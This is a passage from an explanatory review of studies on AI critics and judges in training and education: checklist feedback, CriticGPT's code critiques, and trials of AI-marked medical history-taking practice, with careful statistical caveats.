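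In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about instruction following. For each request, a model wrote a checklist of what a good answer had to do. AI judges then scored the answer on each item, and small programs checked items that code could verify, such as a required word. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on this feedback and compared the result with other methods, including training on the scores of existing reward models. Only the checklist method improved the model on all five benchmarks. The model gained 6 points on InFoBench and 4 on the strictest measure in FollowBench, both of which rely largely on AI judges. It also improved on IFEval, where a program instead of an AI judge checks whether the answer obeys the instruction.

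OpenAI had taken a different approach with CriticGPT, a model that writes comments on computer code (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). The researchers had contractors insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and describe each bug as if they had just found it. This gave the researchers a known error to check the critic's comments against, so a comment that missed the bug was a failure however polite or helpful it sounded.

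CriticGPT caught more bugs than paid human reviewers. For naturally occurring mistakes in ChatGPT's output, evaluators preferred CriticGPT's comments to human ones 63% of the time. However, CriticGPT also reported more nonexistent bugs than the reviewers did. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

These critics commented on finished code, so the experiment doesn't show that a model trained on their comments would write better programs. CriticGPT is evidence that developers can train a critic to find errors, at least in a field where developers can plant errors. This is relevant because the judges in the JudgeProfile study seemed to have trouble telling which answer was more accurate.

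### Students who practised with AI

In trials with human learners, AI feedback has also improved substance more than manner. Huang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Medical Large Language Model-Based System Improves History-Taking Performance Among Medical Students*, randomly divided 50 trainees at a Chinese hospital into two groups that practised history taking for an hour a week over eight weeks. One group interviewed a virtual patient by voice and received a report in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked them against the criteria of the national residency examination. The other group role-played with one another.

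An examiner then watched each trainee interview a person acting as a patient. The AI group averaged 84.31 out of 100 and the role-play group 80.56 (p = 0.040). The examiner also gave marks out of ten for five skills:

| Skill | AI practice | Role-play | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical organisation | 8.31 | 7.68 | 0.011 |
| Clinical reasoning | 8.24 | 8.00 | 0.204 |
| Completeness of the history | 8.12 | 7.92 | 0.238 |
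| Communication | 7.80 | 7.94 | 0.448 |
| Humanistic care | 7.84 | 7.95 | 0.726 |

The pattern is the opposite of what a bias towards tone would produce, but it is weak evidence. Only the difference in logical organisation is statistically significant, and it would narrowly miss the stricter threshold of 0.01 that researchers often apply when testing five skills at once. The examiner knew which group each trainee belonged to. The paper also gives two different standard deviations for the role-play group's total, 3.41 and 7.41. The larger fits the reported p-value much better, so scores in that group varied a good deal and the gap between the groups is less impressive than it looks.

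It is also unclear whether the feedback caused the gain. The AI group got through about twice as many cases, because trainees in the other group had to agree on roles and set up each scene. Huang and colleagues think this extra practice may explain part of the improvement. The virtual patient's mechanical voice could explain why communication did not improve, since trainees in the other group had practised by talking to one another.

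A larger American project produced mixed results. *MedSimAI* (Hicke, Sewell and colleagues, 2026) offered simulated patients to students at three medical schools, and 410 students completed 1,024 interviews. After each interview, a model marked the student on a checklist and a communication scale, quoting the student's words as evidence. At one school, the first class with access to the system averaged 88.8 for history-taking in the clinical examination, compared with 82.8 for the class before it. That is a large difference, and teachers there said the system was the biggest change to the course between the two years, but the classes may have differed in other ways. At a second school, 88 students who volunteered to use the system did no better in the skills it covered than 91 who did not volunteer.

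The system's records slightly hint at a bias towards manner. Students who completed more sessions covered no more of the checklist, but their communication scores were 0.019 points higher on a five-point scale for each extra session, or about 0.2 points for ten. The AI marker gave these scores, and the students chose how much to practise, so the association could easily have another cause.

Hicke and colleagues also cite a single-blind randomised trial at two sites, in which students who prepared with AI patients did slightly better in their clinical examination. Like Huang's, that trial tested practice and feedback together. The Stockholm study by Borg and colleagues is more informative about feedback, because its groups differed only in whether they received AI feedback. It also found a gain in history taking but not in communication.

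### What the successes have in common

In nearly all of these cases, the critic had something definite to check against. AMIE's critic and the ResidencyRL judge had the diagnosis, CriticGPT's trainers knew where the bug was, and the Chinese trainees' marker had the official examination criteria. A known answer should help by making the critic less likely to rely on style, as the reward model in the earlier example did.

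Only the rubric and checklist experiments tested such a feature by changing the kind of feedback and comparing the trained models. They are good evidence that specific criteria can work better than an overall score. Specific criteria are not enough, though. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical rubrics were also very specific, but they put little weight on correctness, and the model trained on them made more false claims. In ResidencyRL, one invented fact could lower the reward by two thirds of the maximum. This difference may explain why the physicians found no increase in invented facts, although the two projects also used very different models and tasks.

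Liévin and colleagues could test these explanations by repeating their training with one change at a time. One run would withhold the diagnosis from the judge, another would have the judge read the whole conversation and give all its marks in a single call, and a third would drop the penalties. If physicians then found that empathy improved more and history taking improved less, the design of the reward would explain the original result. If they found the same improvements as before, the judge may have been able to recognise a better consultation without the extra help.
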